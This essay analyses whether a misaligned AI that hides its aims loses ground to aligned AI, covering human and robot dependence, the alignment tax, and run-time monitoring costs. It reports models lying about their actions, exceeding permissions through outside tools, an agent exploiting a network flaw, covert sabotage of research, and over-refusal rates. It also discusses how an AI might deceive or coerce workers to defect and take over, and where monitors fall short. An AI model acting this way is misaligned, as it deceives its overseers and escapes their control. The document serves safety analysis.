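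Reading a model's reasoning is useful partly because it costs much less than having experts redo the model's work. If the reasoning becomes less informative, developers have to pay more for the same chance of catching a problem. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not exist yet. The trend extends to OpenAI, whose evaluations, as described in eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, found that model more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions but harder to monitor through its reasoning.

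The cancellation of a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shows how much an AI can lose by failing an alignment test. OpenAI cancelled the release in September 2026, the month before the planned launch. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but was more often dishonest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models instead.

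If GPT-6.1 Astra had had a long-term aim, failing the tests days or weeks before the planned launch would have hindered that aim by keeping the model from OpenAI's users. This supports the view that discovery sets a misaligned AI back, and perhaps Ord's point about replacement. It is much weaker evidence about how much an AI loses by hiding successfully, because the tests caught a model that behaved badly while its developers were watching. A model with a long-term plan would have had every reason to behave well until after the release. OpenAI also lost something, since it gave up a more capable product.

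Google's model stopped mentioning shortcuts on individual tasks, and OpenAI's misreported its own actions. Neither company found a model that hid its aims for months to gain power. Anthropic found something somewhat closer to this when it reviewed test transcripts in which models covertly sabotaged AI research because they objected to the experiment. Those models had a motive and tried to conceal it, but only within a single piece of work. Anthropic was also cautious about treating the models' written reasoning as evidence of what they were thinking, since it may not be faithful.

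The evidence so far suggests that hiding its aims for a short time handicaps a misaligned AI only slightly, while being exposed sets it back a lot. No one has measured how much it would be handicapped by staying hidden for years across thousands of copies.

### How hiding could end

A misaligned AI could stop hiding by defecting openly before it can survive without people. It could then put all its effort into its own aim and steal, but it would lose its owner's computers, money and legal standing. The system in the hypothetical case used 5% of its capacity for itself. If it kept at least 5% of its total capacity after breaking away, it would have at least as much for its own aim as before. If it kept only 2%, it would have less than half as much, and people would be trying to shut it down. Defection would end the handicap of hiding, but fighting people may be a larger handicap. An AI that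 faces replacement might defect anyway.

The delay argument assumes that the handicap ends when the AI becomes autonomous. Once people can neither stop the AI nor withhold anything it needs, it gains nothing from their trust, and the handicap disappears. People might not notice when this happens, because the AI could keep hiding its aims for a while to get further ahead, and its developers would see the same helpful system as before.

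The need to hide may also never fully end. An AI that no longer needs its developers may still exist alongside states with armies, aligned AI systems, and other misaligned AIs with different aims. If any of them could hurt it and would do so on learning its aims, it would have to keep hiding its plans. Premise 1 of the delay argument, that the handicaps end at autonomy, would then be false.

Even a small remaining handicap would greatly prolong the aligned side's lead. If the misaligned side in the original share model kept losing 3% of its growth after year five, a lead of 99 to 1 would last about 552 years instead of 224. A 5% handicap would equal the tax, so the aligned side would keep its lead for as long as both lasted.

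That outcome depends on watchers who can recognise a dangerous aim and are willing to act against it. A state might prefer to trade with a powerful misaligned AI, which could then be fairly open about its aims. The watchers might also distrust aligned systems, which would then have to use resources to prove their intentions. The aligned side would benefit only from the difference between this burden and the misaligned AI's burden of hiding its aims, and that difference could be close to zero if outsiders cannot tell the two kinds of AI apart.

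## Dependence on people and physical infrastructure

A misaligned AI that hid its aims perfectly would still stop running if nobody repaired its power supply. This need for human labour is the other main part of its temporary handicap, and may end before or after its need to hide. Some forecasters think AI might be able to do without people in less than five years, while others think it might never be able to.

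### What keeps an AI running

An AI system runs on chips in a data centre, which need constant electricity and cooling. For now, people repair the pumps, transformers and power lines when they wear out. People also build the data centres. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the United States cannot wire, cool or commission new ones without electricians, pipefitters, welders and other tradespeople.

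AI chips eventually fail, and running more AI takes more of them. Making a chip starts with very pure quartz, which workers mine and refiners turn into silicon. Other plants slice the silicon into wafers, and lithography machines use light to print circuits on them. Chip plants, or fabs, are already highly automated, but people still do much of the maintenance. Samsung formed a team in 2026 to put robots into its fabs, probably starting with preventive maintenance, which "still depends heavily on engineers" (Wang, 2026, *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*).

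The supply chain starts with mines and refineries all over the world. China refines 80 to 90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025). An AI without human help would need robots for all of this work, and those robots would need motors, gears and batteries from factories with suppliers of their own.

An AI that stopped cooperating with people would need its own power and repairs immediately, but would have longer to get a chip factory working. A data centre stops soon after its backup power runs out, whereas an AI with a large stock of chips could go years without new ones. If a fifth of its remaining chips failed each year, it would still have about a third of the original stock after five years.

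### Self-sufficient AI and two forecasts

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes self-sufficiency as a milestone. An AI population is self-sufficient if it has the chips, power plants, factories and robots to keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. At first it might fit more copies onto the same hardware by making its code more efficient. Later it would need new mines, chip fabs and power stations, and might have to cope with pollution from its own industry or protect itself against geomagnetic storms.

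The milestone depends on what people have let AI run as well as on what AI can do. Suppose an AI could operate power plants through robots, but people still ran the plants. If everyone died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra expects only a short delay between AI becoming able to do such work and people handing it over, because AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate their own work once they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold up adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

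In January 2026 Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She also expected a period when nobody could be sure whether it existed, because robots would do most of the work and it would be unclear whether they could replace the few remaining human workers.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks self-sufficient AI will take much longer. He and Cotra debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* in *Asterisk* magazine in 2026. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10%, and gave a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

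Lee's main reason was that robots tend to spread more slowly than people expect. Six years earlier, he had written that the company Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that already worked well, seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Similarly, Waymo has working software for driverless cars but needs years to build and license enough of them to replace most taxis.

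### What divides the forecasts

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their intelligence. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough, especially their hands, which have trouble picking things up without crushing them.

Some evidence from China supports Cotra. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a centre with more than 100 humanoids, where a dozen trainers in headsets guide some of them through simple tasks. A novice trainer may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced trainer may need 50. Executives and researchers told Reuters that Chinese robots have excellent hardware but lack the intelligence for general work.

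Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, also thinks hardware is not the bottleneck. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Amputees have farmed and welded with two-fingered hooks that have no sense of touch. A simple gripper can evidently do skilled work if whoever controls it is competent.

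Lee's doubts about hands also have support. A human hand has about two dozen degrees of freedom, or separate ways its joints can bend, and about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands have up to 27 degrees of freedom, but Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, finds that none come close to combining a human hand's flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but the sensors do not survive heavy use.

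Better intelligence could make up for some weaknesses in a robot's hardware. Lee accepted that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. It is harder to see how intelligence alone would make up for a body that keeps breaking. Lee's example was a robot that goes back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out.

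Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour, but this leaves out repairs. The robot would bring in about $5,000 a week, so a $5,000 repair every week would use up everything it earned. An AI trying to survive without people might accept this, since having working robots would matter more to it than profit.

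#### Building enough robots

Lee expects that, even with a good prototype, producing 100 million to a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair will take 10 to 20 years. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Reaching 100 million a year would take between 12 and 13 doublings, or a little over six years at that pace. If each doubling took a year, it would take over 12 years, which is within Lee's range.

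Denain and Rivière don't trust the six-month figure much, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They also consider a scenario in which demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots have become able to do most manual work. In that case, they judge an annual rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. The tightest constraint is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Existing output of these gears would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

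Production has continued to rise quickly. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives estimates for the first half of 2026 that range from 19,100 humanoids worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Even the lowest exceeds Epoch's estimate for all of 2025. This growth fits Cotra's forecast better than Lee's, but it doesn't show that the robots can do useful work or last long enough to pay for themselves.

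#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that aren't written in any manual, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

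Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this unwritten knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more intelligent AI could also work much of it out from textbooks and trial and error. Lee questioned how much a fab would gain from replacing its workers. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that a shortage of trained people makes it hard to build fabs in new places. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but suspected that the unwritten knowledge was itself the bottleneck.

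An AI that hid its aims could learn from fab workers for years, since they would have no reason to distrust it. If it stopped cooperating with people before it had learned enough, it would be in the same position as Lee's survivors.

#### Routes that bypass robots

Self-sufficiency might not require millions of humanoid robots. Cotra suggested that superintelligent systems could direct laboratory work to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She did not think anyone could put the chance of this very low. Lee did not rule it out, but noted that although aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, engineers are nowhere near building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. The technology for a hand that heals after a cut might likewise take decades to develop. This route has no production trend to track, so people might have little warning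 if it worked.

### The industrial explosion

If robots could do all the work of making more robots, growth could become much faster. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar (2025), divides this process into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them as they worked and coordinate whole factories. Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold, partly because average workers and firms would catch up with the best and office workers would move into manual jobs.

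Robots replace the human workers in the second stage. Forethought estimates that the robot population would at first double in about a year. One basis for this estimate is that US manufacturing produces roughly half the value of its physical capital each year, so factories that made only more factories would double in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this by a factor of two to four, although construction delays would offset some of the gain. Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make, and Forethought expects the growth rate to double after the robot population has doubled between one and five times.

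The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything physics allows. Forethought suggests that doubling times could fall to days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that evolution shows only that such speeds are possible, and that a superintelligence could probably design something faster.

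Binder reaches a similar figure for the second stage by another method, using 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. The first doubling of total output would take several years, however, because the economy would start with very few robots and automated factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise concludes that the number of robots might double in months, because a $100,000 humanoid could pay for itself in under six months.

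These estimates all assume that AI can control machines well enough to do the physical work, and Lee's doubts are largely about whether that will happen soon. The estimates indicate how fast the economy might grow once people are no longer needed, but not when that will be.

They also reveal a weakness in the share model, which used the same growth rate before and after the handicap ended at time T. If growth is slow while AI still needs people and fast afterwards, the aligned side gains little from each year of handicap and then quickly loses that gain to its alignment tax. Suppose growth is 3% a year before T and then rises to the model's rate of 0.5. With the earlier 40% handicap and 5% tax, each year of handicap would postpone parity by about six months instead of eight years. Influence based on computing power may already be growing much faster than 3%, in which case each year of handicap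 would postpone parity for longer.

### When people can refuse

Aligned AI needs the same power stations, chip factories and mines as misaligned AI. If a shortage of electricians slows both sides equally, their relative positions do not change. Dependence handicaps the misaligned side only when people refuse to work for it but keep working for the aligned side.

Refusing to work for a misaligned AI is most useful near the end of the supply chain, where people can tell one system from another. A technician in a data centre can disconnect a particular group of servers, but a copper miner in Chile doesn't know which AI will use the metal, and could only hurt the misaligned side by cutting off everyone. Even near the end of the chain, refusal may harm others. If a hospital's systems run in the same building as the misaligned AI, cutting the power will harm the hospital too.

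To refuse support to a misaligned AI, people also have to know that it is misaligned. An AI that hides its aims gets the same electricity, chips and repairs as any other system, so its dependence on people adds no further handicap until they find out. They can then take all of this away, which is a large part of why the AI has to hide. Most of a hidden AI's handicap from dependence is therefore the need to hide, and the share model should not count it twice. An AI that had openly defected could be unable to grow at all, and its existing hardware would gradually fail.

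People might keep the power to refuse to work even after they do very little of it. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest. Binder argues that this would not slow growth much. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before more workers were needed. Both could be right, in which case the economy might grow enormously and people could still halt it if enough of them were willing to act together.

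### Power before self-sufficiency

Cotra thinks AI systems could take over the world and keep control while they still depended on people for important physical tasks. They would need to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, since otherwise they would not survive either. But their dependence could stop being a handicap much earlier, once people were no longer able or willing to refuse to do those tasks.

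In the debate, Cotra asked Lee about an AI population that relied on a thousand unskilled people wearing head cameras and taking instructions through earpieces. Lee thought something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but that it would take tens of millions of people. Someone has to be at the mine when a machine breaks, and others have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. He hoped people would not put up with this.

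The number of workers a misaligned AI needs matters because a small workforce is much easier to recruit. If one adult in 100,000 would knowingly work for such an AI, it could find more than 50,000 willing people worldwide. That would be more than enough if it needed 10,000 workers, provided they were in the right places, but far too few if it needed 10 million.

A misaligned AI could deceive people who would not knowingly help it. A contractor who receives an ordinary order and is paid on time has little reason to ask whether a person placed it. Deception would get the work done, but the AI would still be handicapped by having to hide. Coercion would not require secrecy, but the AI would need some way to punish people who disobeyed, such as control of weapons or food, and would have to watch for sabotage.

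Forethought's first stage could make all of this easier. If millions of people already took instructions from AI through an earpiece, a misaligned system could give them new instructions without their noticing a change. Workers could refuse, but might not realise they had a reason to.

#### How much people still add

A later post in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes a more gradual end to dependence. AI reaches "adequacy" in an industry when removing every person would no longer cut output to zero. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only makes a computer play worse.

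In the share model, the handicap would therefore shrink over time instead of disappearing at T. An AI that had just become adequate at making chips and power might survive a break with people but lose nearly all of its output. If a later break would reduce its output by 25%, and growth fell in proportion, its handicap would still be five times the 5% alignment tax used earlier. The aligned side would keep gaining on it until the loss fell below about 5%.

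The handicap could continue after the AI becomes minimally self-sufficient if people refuse to help it. It could also end earlier if the AI can hire, deceive or coerce enough people. Cotra's milestone is therefore a useful marker for T, but it doesn't define T.

### Choosing how long people stay necessary

A misaligned AI doesn't have to build the robots that would free it from people, because companies are already trying to build them for their own reasons. *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) describes Samsung's plans for unmanned fabs after a costly dispute over bonuses. Workers had shown they could put pressure on the company, which gave it a reason to try to do without them. *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the three rival chipmakers are working on shared charging standards for fab robots to prepare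 for fabs without people.

How long AI depends on people is therefore partly a choice. Forethought notes that people may decide not to automate all physical labour, and a country could keep human crews in its power stations long after robots could replace them. Any growth it gave up for safety would be part of its alignment tax.

Binder doubts that such restraint would last. A state that banned the robots would lose business to its neighbours, and a country that banned them would fall behind others. If output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought discuss whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to build advanced AI but still win the industrial one. The decision about restraint would then rest partly with governments whose workers are not free to refuse.

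A narrower form of restraint would be to automate mines and factories but reserve a few jobs for people, such as control of the power supply to large data centres. By Binder's arithmetic, this would do little to slow growth. But the reserved jobs would protect people only if the AI could not take them over. If it controlled thousands of capable robots nearby, it could replace the workers as soon as they refused to cooperate.

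### How long the dependence could last

If T is the date when AI becomes self-sufficient, Cotra forecasts that it could come as early as 2031 and more likely than not will come by early 2036, about four to nine years from the end of 2026. Lee forecasts a wait of roughly 20 to 50 years, with a substantial chance of a longer one and a 10 to 20% chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient. If it never does, people could always halt a misaligned AI, and the first premise of the delay argument would be false unless the AI could stop them from refusing.

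If T is instead the date when an AI could rely on people who follow its instructions, both ranges move earlier. In Lee's view, that date could come a decade or more before robots can do everything. Cotra doesn't give a separate date for it, but considers the weaker milestones more relevant to policy.

Lee and Cotra would both change their minds in response to evidence about robots. Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if humanoids became cheap and easy to repair and their numbers rose quickly. If robotics advanced but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years.

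Cotra most wants to measure how many people are needed to keep today's AI population running. She guesses tens of millions. An annual count would show how quickly the number was falling and whether it was nearing the thousands of people that an AI might be able to recruit or coerce.

Samsung's 2030 target offers an earlier test of one of the hardest steps. If a leading fab could by then run for a year without maintenance engineers, Lee's 20-year minimum would look too long. If robots were still only moving parts while engineers repaired the machines, Cotra's ten years would look too short.

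## What alignment costs and whether the cost lasts

How long the misaligned side's handicap lasts depends partly on how long AI needs people. The alignment tax has no single end date, because its parts could shrink or grow separately. Developers and researchers have published figures for some of these parts, but none measures lost growth, the quantity used in the share model. Converting them takes some guesswork.

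### Costs that are not part of the tax

A safety cost is part of the alignment tax if it would disappear once everyone knew that the AI was trying to do what its users wanted. Nobody would then need to search for hidden aims, but safeguards against misuse would still be necessary, because an AI that helps its users will also help one who wants to rob a bank.

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Because a measure against misuse caused the drop, it is not evidence of how much alignment lowers a model's performance.

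Excessive caution is a separate problem, although some researchers call it a safety tax. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones, across questions about 16 countries. In two model families, the gap widened with each further stage of training. Refusal rates did not differ noticeably between larger and smaller models. Some models refused even though their internal probabilities matched people's answers. They still had the knowledge, so better training might remove the excessive caution.

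Safety programmes often serve several purposes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's new safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its model Astra might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks. Some of the cost of these safeguards would remain even if Astra were perfectly aligned, so OpenAI's figures probably overstate the alignment tax.

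### Research and delayed release

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It paused again in September, after an agent in training found a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

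If the two pauses had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, they would have set it back about 25 days. At the share model's growth rate of 0.5 a year, that would leave the company about 3% smaller than it would have been without them. Smaller training jobs continued during the August pause, which suggests the delay was shorter. But OpenAI also described "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in mid-August many other jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems.

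How much a delay at one company hurts the aligned side depends on which rival gains ground. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic said in August it did not need to slow down. If OpenAI loses ground to a rival whose AI is also aligned, the aligned side loses little, but the delay helps the misaligned side if the rival's AI is secretly misaligned.

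Releases have also slowed, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) attributes to the company's stricter requirements. A model now has to pass one safety review before staff can use it outside the isolated research systems, and another before the public can.

Whether these delays compound depends on how the company builds its next model. Suppose every model spends an extra month in testing while work on its successor continues. Each release arrives a month late, but the pace of progress stays the same, so this is a level cost. If the company needs the finished model to help build the next one, each extra month of testing also delays every later model, and it becomes a growth cost. There are signs that this is starting to happen. In *openai shares some alignment problems*, the commentator thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who welcomed the company's decision to take down a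 popular internal system for more testing "at expense to internal acceleration".

Research can be a one-time expense, because a method that works can be reused on later models, but developers may have to gather new evidence that each model is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If the documents took the same effort every time, they would become a smaller share of the budget as training runs grew. But the effort may also grow. OpenAI acknowledges that new complexity emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to be as rigorous about AI models as about aviation or nuclear power.

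### Performance lost in training

Training a model to be safe can make it worse at other things. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as this loss:

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

Here θ_pre is the model before safety training, θ_safe is the model afterwards, and Φ is a model's score on a set of general tests. If the model scored 80 before and 77 afterwards, the tax would be 3 points. The proposed remedy adjusts each safety update so that, to a first approximation, it leaves general performance unchanged.

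Several studies have found a loss of this kind. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. In another, researchers trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety data and found that greater safety came with a greater loss of general ability.

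The survey defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss, which seems too strong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, notes that such studies measure different aspects of the trade-off, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall as the other rises. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a "marginal effect on general capabilities" from adding synthetic text to a model's initial training data. The method also requires no new algorithm, which makes it easier to adopt.

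A loss in test scores can be converted into a delay. If models gained 20 points a year on some test, a 3-point loss from alignment would put aligned models about eight weeks behind. Even if each new aligned model lost 3 points, the gap would stay at about eight weeks unless the weaker models also slowed the research that produced their successors.

It is harder to say what the developer gains by giving up the 3 points. Much safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, partly as protection against misuse. It may also teach a model with a hidden aim to behave well whenever it is tested. Nobody knows the cost of training that reliably removes such an aim, because nobody can yet confirm that the training has worked.

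### Checking at run time

The best measurement of any part of the tax comes from OpenAI's monitoring. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that this took about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, although the figure varied a lot between tasks. OpenAI told customers it would not bill them for the monitoring.

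If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, a 20% overhead would put a developer about three months behind a rival with no monitoring. It would stay three months behind as long as the overhead stayed at 20%. But the share of work being monitored can also rise. In August the monitoring requirement covered training and evaluations with tools, plus all use of Astra with tools. 日本時事新聞 reported that by November OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most settings, inside and outside the company.

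Better detectors could reduce the overhead, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the small detectors use 2% as much computing power as the activity they monitor. They send 5% of the activity to an investigator that uses twice as much computing power as the activity it examines, which adds 10%. That investigator passes 0.4% of all activity to a second investigator that uses 20 times as much computing power as the activity it examines, which adds 8%. The total overhead is 20%. If better detectors halved the number of cases reaching each investigator, the total would fall to 11%.

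Monitoring could also take more effort. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two rough indicators of how well people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning: how much the model can work out without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent.

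If a weak monitor can check a strong model, the monitoring overhead will become trivial as models grow, but if the monitor always has to be about a fifth as large as the model it monitors, the 20% overhead will be permanent.

### Human approval

Human approval takes up a larger share of the total time as AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes ten hours to do some work and a person then takes an hour to approve it. Approval accounts for one hour in 11, or 9% of the total. If a faster AI does the same work in one hour, approval accounts for 50%. If an even faster one does it in six minutes, approval accounts for 91%. That AI is 100 times as fast as the first, but approved work arrives only ten times as fast.

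An AI can start on something else while it waits for human approval, so the number of reviewers becomes the limit. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about how fluids move. If each agent had needed one minute of human approval an hour, 167 people would have had to be reviewing at any given time. 日本時事新聞 reports that, during training, OpenAI's models perform huge numbers of actions that nobody looks at individually.

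The September network incident gives some idea of how slow people are by comparison. The monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a control system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though someone still has to decide to give that order.

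People could review a random sample of the work instead. Suppose an AI does 100,000 tasks and misbehaves in 100 of them. Reviewers who checked 1% of the tasks would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one bad one, for a hundredth of the labour. This works for minor misconduct that the AI repeats, but it's not much use against a single act that does irreversible harm, so human approval of the most dangerous actions may be the last part of the alignment tax to disappear.

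### Restraint in what AI may do

Aligned AI also loses time and opportunities when people limit what it may do. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone during research, so it trains its frontier models without internet access. Staff can later use a model outside this isolation, with access to the internet and to the company's internal messages and source code. The limits on each model therefore loosen as evidence about it accumulates, but the next model starts again under the strictest ones.

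Restraint can also conflict with persistence, as it did in GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI delayed. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company had to weigh the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour. A persistent model finishes more work partly because it keeps looking for ways round obstacles, but some obstacles are there for a reason. An AI that pursues only results can ignore them all once nobody can punish it.

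A limit on intelligence would be a much more severe restraint. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. If everyone kept to the same limits, nobody would fall behind. But a misaligned AI that had escaped human control would have no reason to keep to them, and everyone else could then be at a very large disadvantage. The proposal therefore depends on catching such an AI early.

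### Protecting people

The aligned side has to keep people alive and free to make decisions, while a self-sufficient misaligned AI does not. An engineered disease could kill most people and leave every machine running. The aligned side might need vaccines, air filters, shelters and protection against manipulation, none of which would help it grow.

Meeting ordinary human needs should become a small expense. If feeding and housing everyone took 10% of the aligned side's output, and its output grew a thousandfold while those needs stayed the same, the share would fall to 0.01%. The cost of defending against a deliberate attack might not shrink this way, because it depends on how powerful the attacker is and whether attack is cheaper than defence. Some defence spending would be worthwhile anyway, as protection against human terrorists and natural epidemics.

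Once a misaligned AI is self-sufficient, it no longer has a reason to spare human workers. Protecting people could therefore become a greater burden on the aligned side just as the misaligned side's handicap ends.

### How the tax changes as AI improves

Cotton-Barratt's safety tax functions describe how the total burden might change over time. Let C be all the work done so far to make a technology more capable, and S the work needed to keep it safe at that level of capability. The safety tax is S/C, with both measured in money or researcher-months. If a problem has a lasting solution, S eventually stops rising while C continues to grow, and the tax falls towards zero, but if S has to keep up with C, the tax never falls.

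The table gives an invented case between these extremes. The last column shows the tax on the work done since the previous row, which is closer to the tax a developer would face at the time.

| Capability work so far | Safety work needed so far | Average tax | Tax on the latest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

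For a period, the developer in this example must do a third of a unit of safety work for every unit of capability work. A company that could never manage more than 10% would fail then, even though the long-run tax is tiny. Someone who looked only at the first row would not expect this.

Safety work can continue forever while the tax it imposes shrinks. If the safety work needed is always the square root of the capability work, C, the tax is 10% when C is 100, 1% when C is 10,000 and 0.1% when C is a million. Security staff would still find new problems every year, but the aligned side's total loss would be limited if C grew exponentially. The delay argument therefore requires safety work to keep taking a meaningful share of resources, not just to continue forever.

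No amount of safety work removes all risk, so Cotton-Barratt also suggests drawing a separate curve for each level of risk people might accept. If the technology is well understood, the curves lie close together and a little extra spending reduces risk a lot. With AI they may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. A developer could then pay a 20% tax and not know whether the remaining risk was low or high.

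### When the peak might come

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax needed to prevent an existential catastrophe to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems only about as smart as people would have trouble building an independent power base. They would also have trouble secretly running a leading AI laboratory, because one needs an enormous amount of computing power. They might hide inside an existing laboratory and use its resources, but a laboratory that looked for them would have a good chance of finding them.

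In the middle period, AI may speed up capability research much more than safety research. Improvements in capability are easier to test for than improvements in safety, and good tests make research easier to automate. Safety work may also need philosophical judgement that AI acquires later. A large gap is more likely in this period than earlier, when all research moves at a human pace, or later, when AI can speed up nearly everything.

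Cotton-Barratt thinks the required tax will probably have fallen by the time AI is strongly superintelligent. Researchers, helped by AI, may have learned to design minds that reliably think in useful and safe ways and need little supervision. People would also understand the dangers better, which would make it easier to agree on precautions. New kinds of AI could make the old methods obsolete, though some of the general lessons should carry over. He presents this as a rough picture and is not very confident in it.

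One reader doubted that superintelligent AI would acquire the necessary philosophical judgement by default, and put the chance at 30 or 40% even if developers made it try to do what people want. Cotton-Barratt replied that a weaker ability would be enough for his argument, namely competence at complex questions that have factual answers nobody can yet test. He thought that if people kept AI aligned until it had this ability, a later alignment failure would be a small part of the total risk.

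The evidence from 2026 only loosely fits the early part of this picture. A 20% monitoring overhead is already substantial, and laboratories have to accept roughly that much to do the checking that Cotton-Barratt relies on. No direct evidence yet supports his prediction of a small long-run tax, which he bases on how other technologies matured and on the idea that safe minds needing little supervision are possible.

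The tax's effect on the contest between the two sides depends on whether it peaks before or after a misaligned AI breaks away. Suppose the tax is 20% of growth for three years. If the misaligned AI is still hiding inside companies that apply the same safeguards to every system, the tax slows both sides equally and the ratio of their influence does not change. If it has already broken away, the tax slows only the aligned side, whose influence relative to its rival's falls by about 26%. Moderately superintelligent AI might be only just capable of breaking away, so either order is plausible.

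### Trade-offs that may never disappear

Some alignment researchers argue that any advanced AI will involve trade-offs between safety and capability. Staff and computers used for testing are not available for building the next model. An AI works faster if it doesn't wait for human approval. Giving an AI money, extra computers and unrestricted internet access makes it more capable, but also makes its failures more dangerous. An AI that respects laws and customs has to pass up some actions that would work very well.

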